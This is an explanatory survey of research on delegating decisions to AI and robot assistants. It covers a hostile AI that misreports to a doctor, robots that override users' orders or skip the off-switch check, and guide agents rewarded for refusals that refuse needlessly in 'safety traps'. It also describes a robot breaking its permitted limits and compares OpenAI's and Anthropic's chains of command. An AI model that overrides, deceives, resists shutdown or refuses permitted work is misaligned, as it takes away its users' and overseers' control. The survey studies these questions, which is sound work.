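The best cap on the flood wall depends on every need being equally likely. The mayor of a new town with no flood records might not know whether that is true. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who knows the range of possible states and the expert's bias, but not how likely each state is. For each state, she averages her loss over any randomness in the rule, and she judges the rule by the largest of these averages.

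A cap does not help the mayor if she judges by the largest loss. Any permitted height that the engineer would choose freely at some level of need is b too high for that need, so the mayor loses b². He and colleagues show that no fixed delegation set can get the largest loss below b², except by ignoring the engineer's knowledge altogether. In that case the best order is half a metre, with a largest loss of 1/4. So she should leave the choice open if b is at most 0.5, and otherwise give the order.

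She can do better by drawing lots. Suppose b is 0.5. With probability 1/3 she orders a quarter of a metre, and with probability 2/3 she lets the engineer choose anything from half a metre to a metre. If the town needs no wall, she loses 1/16 under the order and 1/4 under the range. If it needs a full metre, she loses 9/16 under the order and nothing under the range. Her average loss is 3/16 in both cases and no higher for any other need, which improves on 1/4.

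The best rule of all always allows one default height, a₀, and never allows the heights just above it. Sometimes it also allows a range above this gap, with lower and upper limits that the mayor draws at random. The default is

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

the gap runs from there to 2b − a₀, and the largest loss is a₀². For b = 0.4, the default is 0.355 metres, the gap ends at 0.445, and the largest loss is 0.126 instead of 0.160.

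The gap keeps the engineer at the default when the need is low. If the town needs no wall, he wants 0.4 metres. The default is 0.045 metres below that and the top of the gap is 0.045 metres above it, so he is just willing to stay at the default. He would prefer any height in between if it were allowed. As the need rises, he becomes more willing to choose a height above the gap.

The randomness does the job that payments would have done. The mayor wants the average height to rise with the need. But as long as that average is below what the engineer wants, he gains by acting as if the need were greater than it is. She can put him off by making the result less predictable when he goes for a higher wall, because variation adds to his loss. Write μ for the average height at need θ and τ for its variance. He has no reason to exaggerate if, as the need rises,

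τ′ = 2(θ + b − μ)μ′,

so that the extra variance cancels what he would gain from a slightly higher average. The variance costs her as much as it costs him, and above a need of 1 − b it is no longer worth it. From there on, the average height stays the same.

This protection is expensive if the mayor turns out not to need it. For b = 0.4, the formulas give:

| Instruction | Average loss if all needs are equally likely | Largest loss at any need |
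|---|---|---|
| Open choice | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Order for 0.5 m | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| Cap at 0.6 m | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| Default, gap and random range | 0.116 | 0.126 |

If every need is equally likely, the random rule is worse on average than a plain order. It also hardly seems worth using when the two sides nearly agree, since at b = 0.2 it lowers the largest loss only from 0.0400 to 0.0393.

Instead of drawing up random lists in advance, the mayor can draw the lower limit of the range at random, announce it, and ask the engineer whether he wants to go beyond the default. If he does, she decides by lot whether to approve, and if she approves, he chooses within the range. He has to hear the lower limit before he answers, because otherwise he would have to decide based on an average over all the limits she might have drawn.

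He and his colleagues compare this to how companies approve investments. Spending on a project stays at a routine level until the project clears a hurdle, and then much larger sums become available. They use this to explain why firms' investment tends to be either very low or fairly high. Economists usually explain the same pattern by the cost of adjustment. Hurdles in real companies also presumably depend more on a project's merits than on a lottery.

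She can use the rule without knowing the engineer's bias exactly. If she knows only that he wants between 0 and b more than she does, she can use the rule for b, because with any given list a less biased engineer never leaves her worse off. But the result depends on what she doesn't know about the needs. According to He and colleagues, related studies find that unbroken ranges, sometimes with random limits, are best again when the user at least knows the average state.

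### An AI that may be hostile

All these users know which way the expert leans. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, drop that assumption. Their user works with an AI that either shares her goal or wants the exact opposite, and she can't tell which. (Users who are mistaken about an AI's goals are a separate problem.)

A doctor must decide which patients to give a risky treatment. Treating someone it helps is worth 1, treating someone it doesn't help is worth −1, and leaving someone untreated is worth 0. She knows from her records how often the treatment works in each group of patients, but not which patients it will help. She gives the AI some further facts about the patients and asks how those facts relate to success. Then she treats everyone for whom the AI reports at least a one-half chance of success.

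She can check that the AI's answer agrees with her records, but this doesn't protect her much. Suppose the treatment helps 40% of patients, and these are exactly the patients with a certain blood marker. At best, the AI reports this and she gets 0.4. At worst, a hostile AI reports that the treatment helps nobody with the marker and two thirds of those without it. This agrees with her records, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. She then treats the 60% without the marker, helps none of them and gets −0.6.

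In this version of the model, she can protect herself only by choosing which facts to reveal. If the treatment helps 25% of patients and the AI learns only which 1% have a rare marker, it can mislead her about at most that 1%, because it can't plausibly claim a 50% success rate among the rest. If the treatment helps 50%, it can make that claim, which may lead her to treat the other 99%.

In the revised *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the doctor decide how many patients in each group to treat, while the AI picks which ones. She can check this limit by counting. If the treatment helps 40% of patients and she treats 40%, the worst a hostile AI can do is pick only patients the treatment doesn't help, so her worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4.

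Limiting the treatment rate doesn't make the AI more worth using, though. If a doctor treats 20% of patients, her best case is 0.2 and her worst case is −0.2. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI's information is unlimited, improving her worst case by one unit lowers her best case by one unit. A doctor who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore ignore the AI.

To get better terms, she has to limit what the AI can find out. Suppose the treatment helps 4/9 of a group and she gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. If the AI can use any information and she treats 4/9 of the group, the best case is 4/9 and the worst is −4/9. The weighted total is −1/9, so she would do better to treat nobody.

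Suppose she gives the AI only facts that can never single out patients with a success rate below 1/3. She treats 1/6 of the group, because that is the largest share that could all be successes while the rest still had a success rate of 1/3. At best she gets 1/6. At worst the treatment still helps a third of the patients she treats, so she gets 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18. The weighted total is 1/36, which is the most she can get.

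The limit applies to only one kind of information. When the treatment helps less than half of a group, the doctor should let the AI identify patients who will clearly benefit, but not those whom the treatment clearly won't help. A friendly AI needs the first kind of information to choose whom to treat, and a hostile one would use the second. If ℓ is the lowest success rate that the facts can reveal, each unit of best-case gain puts 1 − 2ℓ units at risk, which is a full unit when ℓ = 0 and a third of a unit when ℓ = 1/3. Raising ℓ lowers this risk but also reduces the number of patients she can treat this way. When the treatment helps more than half of a group, she would treat everyone without the AI, so she wants its help in finding people to leave out, and the limit is reversed.

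Since ℓ can't be higher than the average success rate of the group, this protection works best when that rate is close to one half. Fudenberg and Liang's example has three age groups:

| Age | Success rate | Use the AI if the weight on the worst case is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

The order of the groups is the paper's result, and the cutoffs follow from its payoff formulas. A doctor who becomes more worried about the AI should stop using it for the oldest patients first. The treatment fails nine times out of ten in that group, so she can be more confident without the AI there than in any other group.

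In practice, the hardest part would be knowing ℓ. The doctor must be sure that no combination of the facts she provides can single out patients with a success rate below 1/3, even though she doesn't know how those facts relate to success. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that their limits are abstract and suggest later work could derive them from the statistical properties of the data.

They also leave open what happens if the AI is only partly on the doctor's side, or if she uses it repeatedly. With repeated use, she could learn from the results which kind of AI she has, but a hostile one would have reason to choose well until she trusted it with more patients.

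## A robot that learns what its user wants from her orders

Fudenberg and Liang's doctor can't tell whether her AI shares her goals. Suppose instead that an assistant's only goal is to satisfy the user's preferences, but it doesn't know what they are. She doesn't need to limit its choices or pay it a bonus, but it can still do the wrong thing because it can learn her preferences only from what she says and does.

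*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined this problem as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on a parameter θ that describes the human's preferences. Only she observes θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it sees what she does. It tries to maximise her payoff rather than copy her, so if it notices that she wants coffee every morning, it should make her coffee instead of wanting coffee itself.

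Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an employee brings his own desires to the job, while a robot's goals differ from its user's only because nobody can describe the user's goals correctly.

### Orders as evidence

An order settled what the assistant would do in the software example, but in an assistance game the robot doesn't have to obey, and an order matters only as evidence about θ. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that take orders from a user who sometimes makes mistakes. One is *blindly obedient* and always does what she says. The other estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and does whatever is best according to that estimate, even if she has just ordered something else. It overrides her because its estimate suggests she has made a mistake, not because the order is dangerous.

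Suppose a robot washes a user's pans, either by hand or in the dishwasher. The same method suits her better for every pan, and the robot starts out thinking each method is equally likely to be the better one. The better method is worth 10 to her and the other is worth nothing. She orders the better method 80% of the time.

She is four times as likely to order the dishwasher if she prefers it (0.8) as if she prefers hand washing (0.2), so each order multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of the method she names. If her first two orders are for the dishwasher, the odds are 16 to 1 that she prefers it. If she then orders hand washing, the odds fall to 4 to 1, an 80% chance that she prefers the dishwasher. Using the dishwasher is then worth 8 on average and obeying her is worth 2, so the robot should override the order.

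The robot will sometimes be wrong to override her. On the third pan, it overrides her when her first two orders agree with each other and the third differs, which happens 16% of the time. It corrects a slip on 12.8% of third pans and rejects a correct order on 3.2%. It therefore uses the better method for 89.6% of third pans, compared with 80% for a robot that always obeys.

Milli and colleagues call the extra payoff the *autonomy advantage* and measure obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. For the third pan, the advantage is 0.96 and obedience is 84%. After many pans, the robot is almost certain what she prefers and follows her orders only when they are right, so the advantage approaches 2 and obedience falls to 80%.

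The best robot provably chooses the action with the highest payoff for its average estimate of its user's preferences. If its model of her is correct, it does at least as well on average as a blindly obedient robot. Blind obedience is just as good only if she never makes mistakes.

A less reliable user gives the robot more to correct but teaches it more slowly. If she were right only 60% of the time, the advantage for the third pan would be 0.48 instead of 0.96, but it would eventually reach 4 instead of 2. Milli and colleagues see the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten *features*, the properties of an action that affect how much the user likes it.

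In this model, the user makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(payoff/β), where a higher β means a less reliable user. In the pan example β is about 7.2, which gives odds of 4 to 1 that she orders the better method when the difference is worth 10. If the difference were worth 30, the odds would be 64 to 1. If the third pan is expensive enough to put that much at stake, an order to wash it by hand outweighs the two earlier orders, and the robot should obey.

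### When the model leaves something out

Now suppose that the user never makes mistakes. One pan in five has a coating that the dishwasher would ruin, so she orders hand washing for those pans and the dishwasher for the rest. The robot's model doesn't include coatings. The robot gets the same mixture of orders as before, one in five of them for hand washing, and treats the hand-washing orders as slips. Once it is confident that she prefers the dishwasher, it overrides every order to wash by hand. The autonomy advantage is now −2 instead of 2.

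In the simulations, a robot whose model lacks relevant features obeys less often than it should, and its autonomy advantage can turn negative. Superfluous features do less harm. If the robot needlessly allows for her preferences to depend on a pan's colour, it learns less about red pans from orders about blue ones and takes longer to become confident enough to override her. Milli and colleagues find that such robots are more obedient and eventually gain the full advantage, so they recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

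Companies also run into the problem of missing features. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave the example of Facebook, whose systems had features for how much people engage with the site but not for how much they regret doing so.

A robot can sometimes detect that its model is missing a feature. Milli and colleagues' simulated robot uses *maximum likelihood*, picking the preferences that would make the user's orders most likely and ignoring what it believed beforehand. Such a robot should follow her first order if any set of preferences in its model would justify it. If it often gets orders that no such preferences would justify, its model is probably missing something. Milli and colleagues therefore had the robot obey its first ten orders while checking how often this happened, and keep obeying if it happened too often. When features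 were missing, this robot did better than one without the check, and when none were missing, it did just as well.

The check wouldn't help with the coated pans, because the robot's model already includes a preference for hand washing, and that preference would justify any single order to wash by hand.

Maximum likelihood also protects against a wrong estimate of the user's reliability. Suppose a robot starts out 90% sure that she prefers the dishwasher, and her first order is to wash by hand. If it thinks she is right 80% of the time, it puts the chance that she prefers hand washing at 31% and overrides her. If it thinks she is right 95% of the time, it puts the chance at 68% and obeys. With equal stakes, it overrides her whenever its initial confidence is higher than its estimate of her reliability. A robot that uses maximum likelihood would obey in either case, because it ignores its initial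 belief about what she prefers.

### Users who teach

So far the user has given orders without considering what the robot will learn from them. But people change their behaviour once they know a system is learning from it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that some people avoid clicking on recommendations they are curious about, because they don't want to see more of the same.

In an assistance game, the robot learns what the user wants from what she does, which gives her a reason to teach it. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a user and a robot make paperclips and staples. She goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that assumes she is working alone would infer that she prefers paperclips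 and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values the two kinds equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games and uses it to study larger ones. In the solutions, the user also teaches the robot, and she gets more of what she wants because the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

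In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) give a case in which a user can't get what she wants unless the robot learns it from her orders. (*Corrigible* means that the user can correct the robot.) The user and the robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and only she knows which. They have already stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, starting with her. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

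Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the user wants the wide shape, and she puts her block at the side. A *literal* robot assumes that she isn't thinking about what it will learn, and that she picks at random from the moves that help build her shape. The side is her only good move if she wants the wide shape, but she would also choose it half the time if she wanted the tall one. The probability that she wants the wide shape therefore rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. This is still less than a half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape.

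If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, and they get the tall shape again, so she can't get the wide shape. More generally, if the robot starts by giving the wide shape a probability of b, a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b), which is below a half whenever b is below a third.

A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the user considers how a literal robot would react when she chooses her move. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because that would leave a literal robot in no doubt. If she puts it at the side, the pragmatic robot concludes that she wants the wide shape and completes it, however unlikely that shape seemed at first.

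At b = 0.2, this reasoning gives a user who wants the tall shape no reason to prefer one move to the other, because a literal robot builds that shape after either. Lazarski and Fisac give her a reason by imagining a literal robot that sometimes chooses badly, but less often when it is surer of her goal. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one −1. If the imagined robot makes mistakes fairly often, a user who wants the tall shape expects 1.76 from putting her block on top and 1.32 from putting it at the side. If it makes hardly any mistakes, the two moves are worth almost the same to her, and only a user who reliably picks the better one would still signal her goal clearly.

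They prove that one round of this reasoning leads to an optimal equilibrium if both players are fully rational and the game is what they call *action-separable*. In such a game, the best moves for signalling one goal are never the best for signalling another, and using them leaves the user no worse off. In the paperclip example, signalling leaves the user slightly worse off, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. They tested their method by calculating what both kinds of robot would believe in the block example for a range of starting probabilities and levels of user rationality, and they report no trials with people.

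### Users who don't teach

A real user may not know that the robot expects a signal. If she wants the tall shape, she may put her block at the side simply because it has to go there at some point, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wide one. At b = 0.2, the chances of building the right shape are:

| | User who signals | User who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

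Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in every game where both players have the same payoff, a literal robot with a user who teaches never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a user who doesn't. A user who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't, because she would teach only if it helped. If she doesn't teach, a literal robot is the best one for her, because it correctly assumes that she isn't teaching. So a robot that doesn't know which kind of user it has risks less by taking her literally.

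Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. The experimenters told one group that another person would learn from their route and that they would get a bonus based on that person's points. Milli and Dragan had both kinds of robot infer from the routes which colours lost points. The literal robot was more accurate even with the group who were trying to teach, though the difference there wasn't statistically significant.

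One reason may be that the model of teaching described only 70% of the people in that group better than the literal model did. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the block example, if 70% of users signalled, a pragmatic robot would still build the right shape 88% of the time, compared with 80% for a literal robot. The pragmatic robot also does better with such a mixture of users in Milli and Dragan's simulations, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

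Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the user more control even if its model of her is wrong. Once she knows what each move signals, she can get either shape, whereas the literal robot in this example never builds the wide one for anyone. This is a good argument for a robot she uses every day and can get to know, but a weaker one for a robot she uses only once.

With a more elaborate code, the user could tell the robot far more than she can with a single move. Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan that if she doesn't care what happens during training, she can use her moves as symbols for any preferences. But if the robot decodes them differently, it can do arbitrarily badly, and may even do the opposite of what she wants. Learning by imitation is safer, because it requires only that people more or less do what they want.

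### Users who overstate

The user has no reason to mislead a robot that shares her goal. But in Immorlica and colleagues' search task, where the assistant has a built-in penalty, misstating her preferences can help or hurt her.

In their numerical example, an assistant writes an e-mail that can be funny or professional. The user's preferences are two weights, one for humour and one for professionalism, whose squares add up to 1. She tells the assistant her weights, and it scores the funny e-mail as her weight on humour minus a penalty of 0.2, and the professional one as her weight on professionalism. It writes the e-mail with the higher score, so it chooses the funny one only if she declares a weight on humour above 0.8, which puts her weight on professionalism below 0.6.

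Suppose her true weights are 0.79 for humour and 0.61 for professionalism. If she declares them honestly, she gets the professional e-mail, worth 0.61 to her. If she exaggerates her humour weight to 0.9, she gets the funny one, worth 0.79.

But the assistant may be able to write e-mails that she hasn't thought of. Suppose one is fully professional and half as funny as the funny one, with a penalty of 0.35, and another scores two thirds on both counts, with a penalty of 0.25. What she gets then depends on what she declares:

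| Declared weight on humour | E-mail | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | Professional and half as funny | 1.01 |
| 0.79 (the truth) | Two thirds on both | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | Funny only | 0.79 |

Exaggerating her liking for humour helped her before, but now it gets her the worst of the three e-mails. She would do best to understate that liking, but she has no reason to unless she knows that the first e-mail is possible.

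In general, a user gains by misdescribing what she wants exactly when another description would get the assistant to do something she likes better. A safety rule can therefore encourage users to reword their requests if it changes the assistant's answer to an honest request but still allows the old answer to a reworded one.

### What silence conveys

In an assistance game, the assistant should draw conclusions from the user's silence, contrary to what the claim about extra orders assumed. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that has a plan but doesn't know whether the user will like it. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or show her the plan and wait. If it waits, she can switch it off or let it go ahead.

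Suppose the plan is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Carrying it out at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits for her decision and she always decides correctly, she stops the plan whenever it is bad, and the average rises to 6. If she lets the robot go ahead, it can be certain that the plan is good.

If the user decides wrongly one time in five, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than the 2 from acting at once, and her silence raises the probability that the plan is good from 60% to 86%. But if the robot had been 90% sure of the plan from the start, acting at once would be worth 8 and waiting only 7. It would then do better to act without waiting for her, for the same reason that the robot in the pan example overrides an order when its confidence exceeds her reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler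 to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches similar conclusions for a robot that must estimate the user's preferences from what she tells it. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If she isn't, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

In the off-switch game, the user has seen the robot's plan before she decides to say nothing. A user who leaves the method open usually hasn't seen what the assistant will do, and she may say nothing because she doesn't mind, trusts the assistant, or never thought about it. Language models face the same ambiguity when a prompt is vague.

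Suppose a new robot washes pans for many users, and one in four users has a pan that the dishwasher would ruin. A ruined pan is a loss of 100 to its owner, and washing a pan by hand is a loss of 10. If users can't give orders, the robot should wash every pan by hand, because the dishwasher would cause an average loss of 25.

Now suppose users can order hand washing, and 90% of those with delicate pans remember to do so. If a user says nothing, the chance that her pan is delicate falls from 25% to about 3%, so the robot should use the dishwasher. The average cost falls from 10 to 4.75, but users who forget to ask for hand washing now lose delicate pans that were safe before anyone could order it.

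Users as a group can also be worse off for having this option. If only half of those who need hand washing remember to ask, the chance that a silent user has a delicate pan is about 14%. The robot should then wash every pan by hand, which keeps the average cost at 10. But if it still assumes that 90% remember, it will put silent users' pans in the dishwasher, and the average cost will rise to 13.75.

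## Commands that an assistant may refuse

Guide dogs are trained to refuse commands that would put their handlers in danger, which is usually called *intelligent disobedience*. If a blind woman tells her dog to cross the road when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. It doesn't doubt that she wants to cross, but it can see the car and she can't. The robot that washed pans, by contrast, overrode an order when it inferred that the user had misstated what she wanted.

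### The handler and the dog

Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, describe a handler and her dog as players in a Stackelberg game. The handler proposes an action, and the dog obeys or disobeys. If it disobeys, she stays where she is. Each action takes her to her goal, harms her or does neither, and the dog can tell which. The handler knows which actions reach her goal, but she can't tell which of the others are harmful.

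The payoffs are as follows, with the handler's first and the dog's second:

| Proposed action | Dog obeys | Dog disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Harms the handler | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Does neither | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

The dog moves last, and it does best by refusing harmful actions and obeying all others. (According to one sentence in the paper, it also refuses harmless detours, but under the adjacent formula and the payoffs it obeys them.) If the handler knows an action that reaches her goal, then in equilibrium she proposes it and the dog obeys, so she gets a payoff of 1 and the dog gets 0.

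The dog's right to refuse matters only when she has no action that reaches her goal in one step. Suppose she has to choose between three unfamiliar paths. None reaches her goal in one step, and one ends in an open trench. If she picks at random and the dog always obeys, her expected payoff is −1/3. If the dog can refuse, it stops her at the trench and lets her take either of the other paths, so she gets 0 and the dog averages 1/3. The right to refuse is worth 1/3 to her. She also no longer has a reason to choose carefully, since every path is worth the same to her.

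The woman at the kerb doesn't quite fit this model. She thinks crossing will take her home, but the handler in the model can always tell which actions reach her goal and never mistakes a dangerous action for one of them.

### What the right to refuse does to an order

To allow for her mistake, suppose with invented numbers that crossing gets her home nine times in ten and otherwise puts her in front of a car. Getting home is worth 1, staying put is worth 0, and an accident is worth -100. For comparison, the table also shows the results if the worst outcome is a splash from a puddle, worth -1.

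| Response to an order to cross | Accident costs 100 | Splash costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog always obeys | −9.1 | 0.8 |
| Dog refuses only dangerous crossings | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dog also refuses one safe crossing in five | 0.72 | 0.72 |

When there are cars on the road, a handler whose dog always obeys should never order it to cross. She stays at home, which has a value of 0, so the right to give the order is worth nothing. If the dog can refuse, the same right is worth 0.9. The claim about extra orders holds in both cases because she can predict how the dog will respond.

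If the only risk is stepping in a puddle, a handler whose dog refuses more than one safe crossing in nine would rather have a dog that always obeys, even if she sometimes gets wet. The right to refuse is therefore most useful for orders that could do serious harm.

Overlooking a danger can be much worse than refusing too often. If the dog misses one car in ten, her average loss from accidents is 1, which is more than the 0.9 she gains from safe crossings. Hornig and Mirsky warn that a real AI system could make this mistake and obey a harmful order.

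The assistant's reason for refusing also matters. The software assistant that could always fall back on the stock fix refused orders because refusing saved it effort, so its refusals helped the user only by coincidence.

### Longer walks

Suppose a handler must choose between two paths without knowing which is safe. One leads to a corner from which she knows the way home, and the other leads into a trench. Getting home is worth 1 and falling in is worth -1. If her dog always obeys, she gets home half the time, for an average payoff of 0. If the dog can refuse, a refusal leaves her where she started but tells her to take the other path, so she always gets home and her payoff is 1.

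That assumes the dog refuses only when it should, but over many steps its payoffs may give it a reason to do otherwise. Hornig and Mirsky describe *safety traps*, sets of places from which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another such place. An example is a courtyard whose only exit is a gate onto a motorway. If the handler proposes the gate ten times, the dog refuses ten times and earns 10, while she gets nothing. The dog would prefer this to taking her home, which would have earned it 0.

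Hornig and Mirsky reply that she can anticipate this. Once she knows an action that reaches her goal, she can keep proposing it. The dog receives a penalty of 1 for each refusal, so it eventually gives in. They conclude that if she can reach the goal from where she starts, optimal play will get her there in finite time.

This reply is less convincing when she can't yet tell a good path from a bad one. Suppose she proposes the safe path first and the dog refuses. The dog loses 1, but she takes the refusal as a warning and proposes the path to the trench. The dog refuses that too and gains 1. She now has no idea which path is safe. If she proposes the trench path again before going back to the safe one, the dog ends up with a net gain.

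The problem comes from rewarding the dog for each danger it averts. If a correct refusal brought no reward, the dog would still refuse harmful orders, because obeying one loses it 1 point. Its highest possible score would then be 0, which it would get by refusing harmful orders and no others.

In the game, a harmful action also stays harmful. But a real road is safe again once the car has passed, so a handler who gives up on the crossing after one refusal may take a long, unnecessary detour. Hornig and Mirsky leave changing surroundings for later work. They offer the game as a test bed for training AI systems and for studying how people react to refusals, but report no such experiments yet.

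Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* also considers refusals based on problems later in a task. A guide robot may refuse a turn that is safe in itself because the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. If it proposes another route now, she can still reach her destination. Mirsky also ranks disobedience by how much the system decides for itself. A guide dog that refuses to move is fairly low on the scale, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle is a step higher. A warehouse robot that breaks out of its fenced area to remove explosives during a fire is near the top.

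Disobeying in Hornig and Mirsky's game always means staying put, but the warehouse robot does something that nobody ordered and that its limits forbid. It therefore has to be right about both the fire and what to do next. Staying put can also be dangerous, for example when a handler's dog stops halfway across the road.

### Lawful instructions

Section 8.09 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, requires an agent to follow his principal's lawful instructions and to act only within the authority the principal has given him.

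An agent's duty to obey covers lawful orders, even unwise ones. If a client tells her broker to sell shares that he is sure will rise, he can warn her, but then he must sell them or stop working for her. If she tells him to forge a signature, he has no duty to obey. Section 8.09 has no exception for a lawful order that endangers the person who gives it, which is the kind of order a guide dog refuses. A human guide might find an exception in his other duties, such as the duty of care.

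When the principal has said nothing, the agent's authority depends on what he reasonably believes she wants. That would rule out the ticket to Japan in the cheesecake story. But the Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so an agent's duties don't bind the program. AI companies have written their own rules about which instructions their models should obey.

### OpenAI's chain of command

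OpenAI's rules for its models are public. The version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

| Level | Who gives the instruction | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer | Companies that build products on the model; OpenAI, for defaults | OpenAI; developers can also change the defaults |
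| User | The person using the product; OpenAI, for defaults | OpenAI and developers; users can also change the defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Developers and users, even by implication |

An explicit order from a user binds the model unless it conflicts with a higher-level instruction, the user has replaced it with a later one, or the model suspects a mistake. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives examples of a rule that users can't override and a default that they can. The model must not help a user make a bomb, whatever she says, but it should generally roast her if she asks, despite its default against abuse.

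A user has to change a user-level default explicitly, but she can change a guideline without mentioning it. For example, if she asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, she implicitly allows it to swear. Web pages and files that the model reads have no authority unless someone with authority gives it to them, so an instruction hidden in a web page isn't an order.

OpenAI has also added rules for what a model should do when the user hasn't told it how to proceed. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the update of 12 September 2025 compared an AI agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. The agent and the user have to agree, explicitly or implicitly, on what the agent may do, which smaller goals it may pursue and what it may spend. The agent should also prefer actions it can reverse, and tell the user about any it can't.

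OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may consider that she once said she likes predictable hours, as long as it tells her so and lets her correct it.

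In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found the chain of command fundamentally the same. He noted that the rule about controlling side effects had moved from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. He also thought the description of the root level put less emphasis on preventing physical harm. In the 2025 version, one purpose of that level was to stop models from directly causing such harm. That would presumably cover a guide robot whose handler orders it into traffic.

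For less serious risks, OpenAI wants the model to warn the user and then let her decide. In one of the new examples, she asks it to order chicken pad thai, and it finds an old e-mail in which she told another restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. It should ask her whether to add a note to the order. Saying nothing would be wrong, but so would adding the note without asking, because she never told the model about the allergy.

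In another example, a user tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a lava cake, it should remind her of the rule and order the cake only if she says she wants it anyway. The claim about extra orders assumed that she always picks the instruction best for her. Someone who knows she will crave cake at midnight may prefer not to be able to give that order then. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making the rule difficult to undo.

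### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has similar layers. Businesses that build on Claude can change its defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can change them within the limits those businesses set. The constitution also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions that nobody can lift.

Within those limits, Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement than on rules for particular cases, including when Claude has no instructions. Claude can decline a task it considers seriously unethical, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not support its objection with lies or sabotage, or resist a shutdown. Its position is roughly that of the dog in Hornig and Mirsky's game, which can refuse to move but can't take the handler somewhere else.

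Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules for how to act, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. OpenAI removed its instructions to love humanity and be curious, and described the change as deleting guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style, and would have given those passages more authority.

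### Whether to aim for obedience

Both companies want a model that usually does what people ask and sometimes refuses. They disagree about whether its main goal should be to follow instructions, with refusals as exceptions, or to produce good outcomes, following instructions because that usually helps.

A developer who aims for obedience only has to teach the system to understand requests and carry them out, not define a good life or a good society. Her mistakes are also easier to correct. Suppose a travel assistant cares too much about saving money, so that every trip it books does its user 10 units of harm in lost sleep. If it follows instructions, the user can tell it to stop after two trips, which limits the harm to 20 units. If it instead pursues her welfare as it understands it, it treats her complaint as only one more piece of evidence. If it is confident enough to ignore her, the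 harm reaches 500 units over 50 trips.

OpenAI also defends obedience as a way to leave people in charge. It would rather have its models follow the chain of command than pursue the benefit of humanity on their own. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the revised Spec, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI also rejects purely literal obedience in the same passage, because it fails in cases that users didn't foresee.

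Critics can reply that an order to stop is no use after a mistake that can't be undone. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up her desktop and loses all her files. It says the assistant should ask her when an action depends on a guess about what she wants, but this helps only if the assistant recognises that it is guessing.

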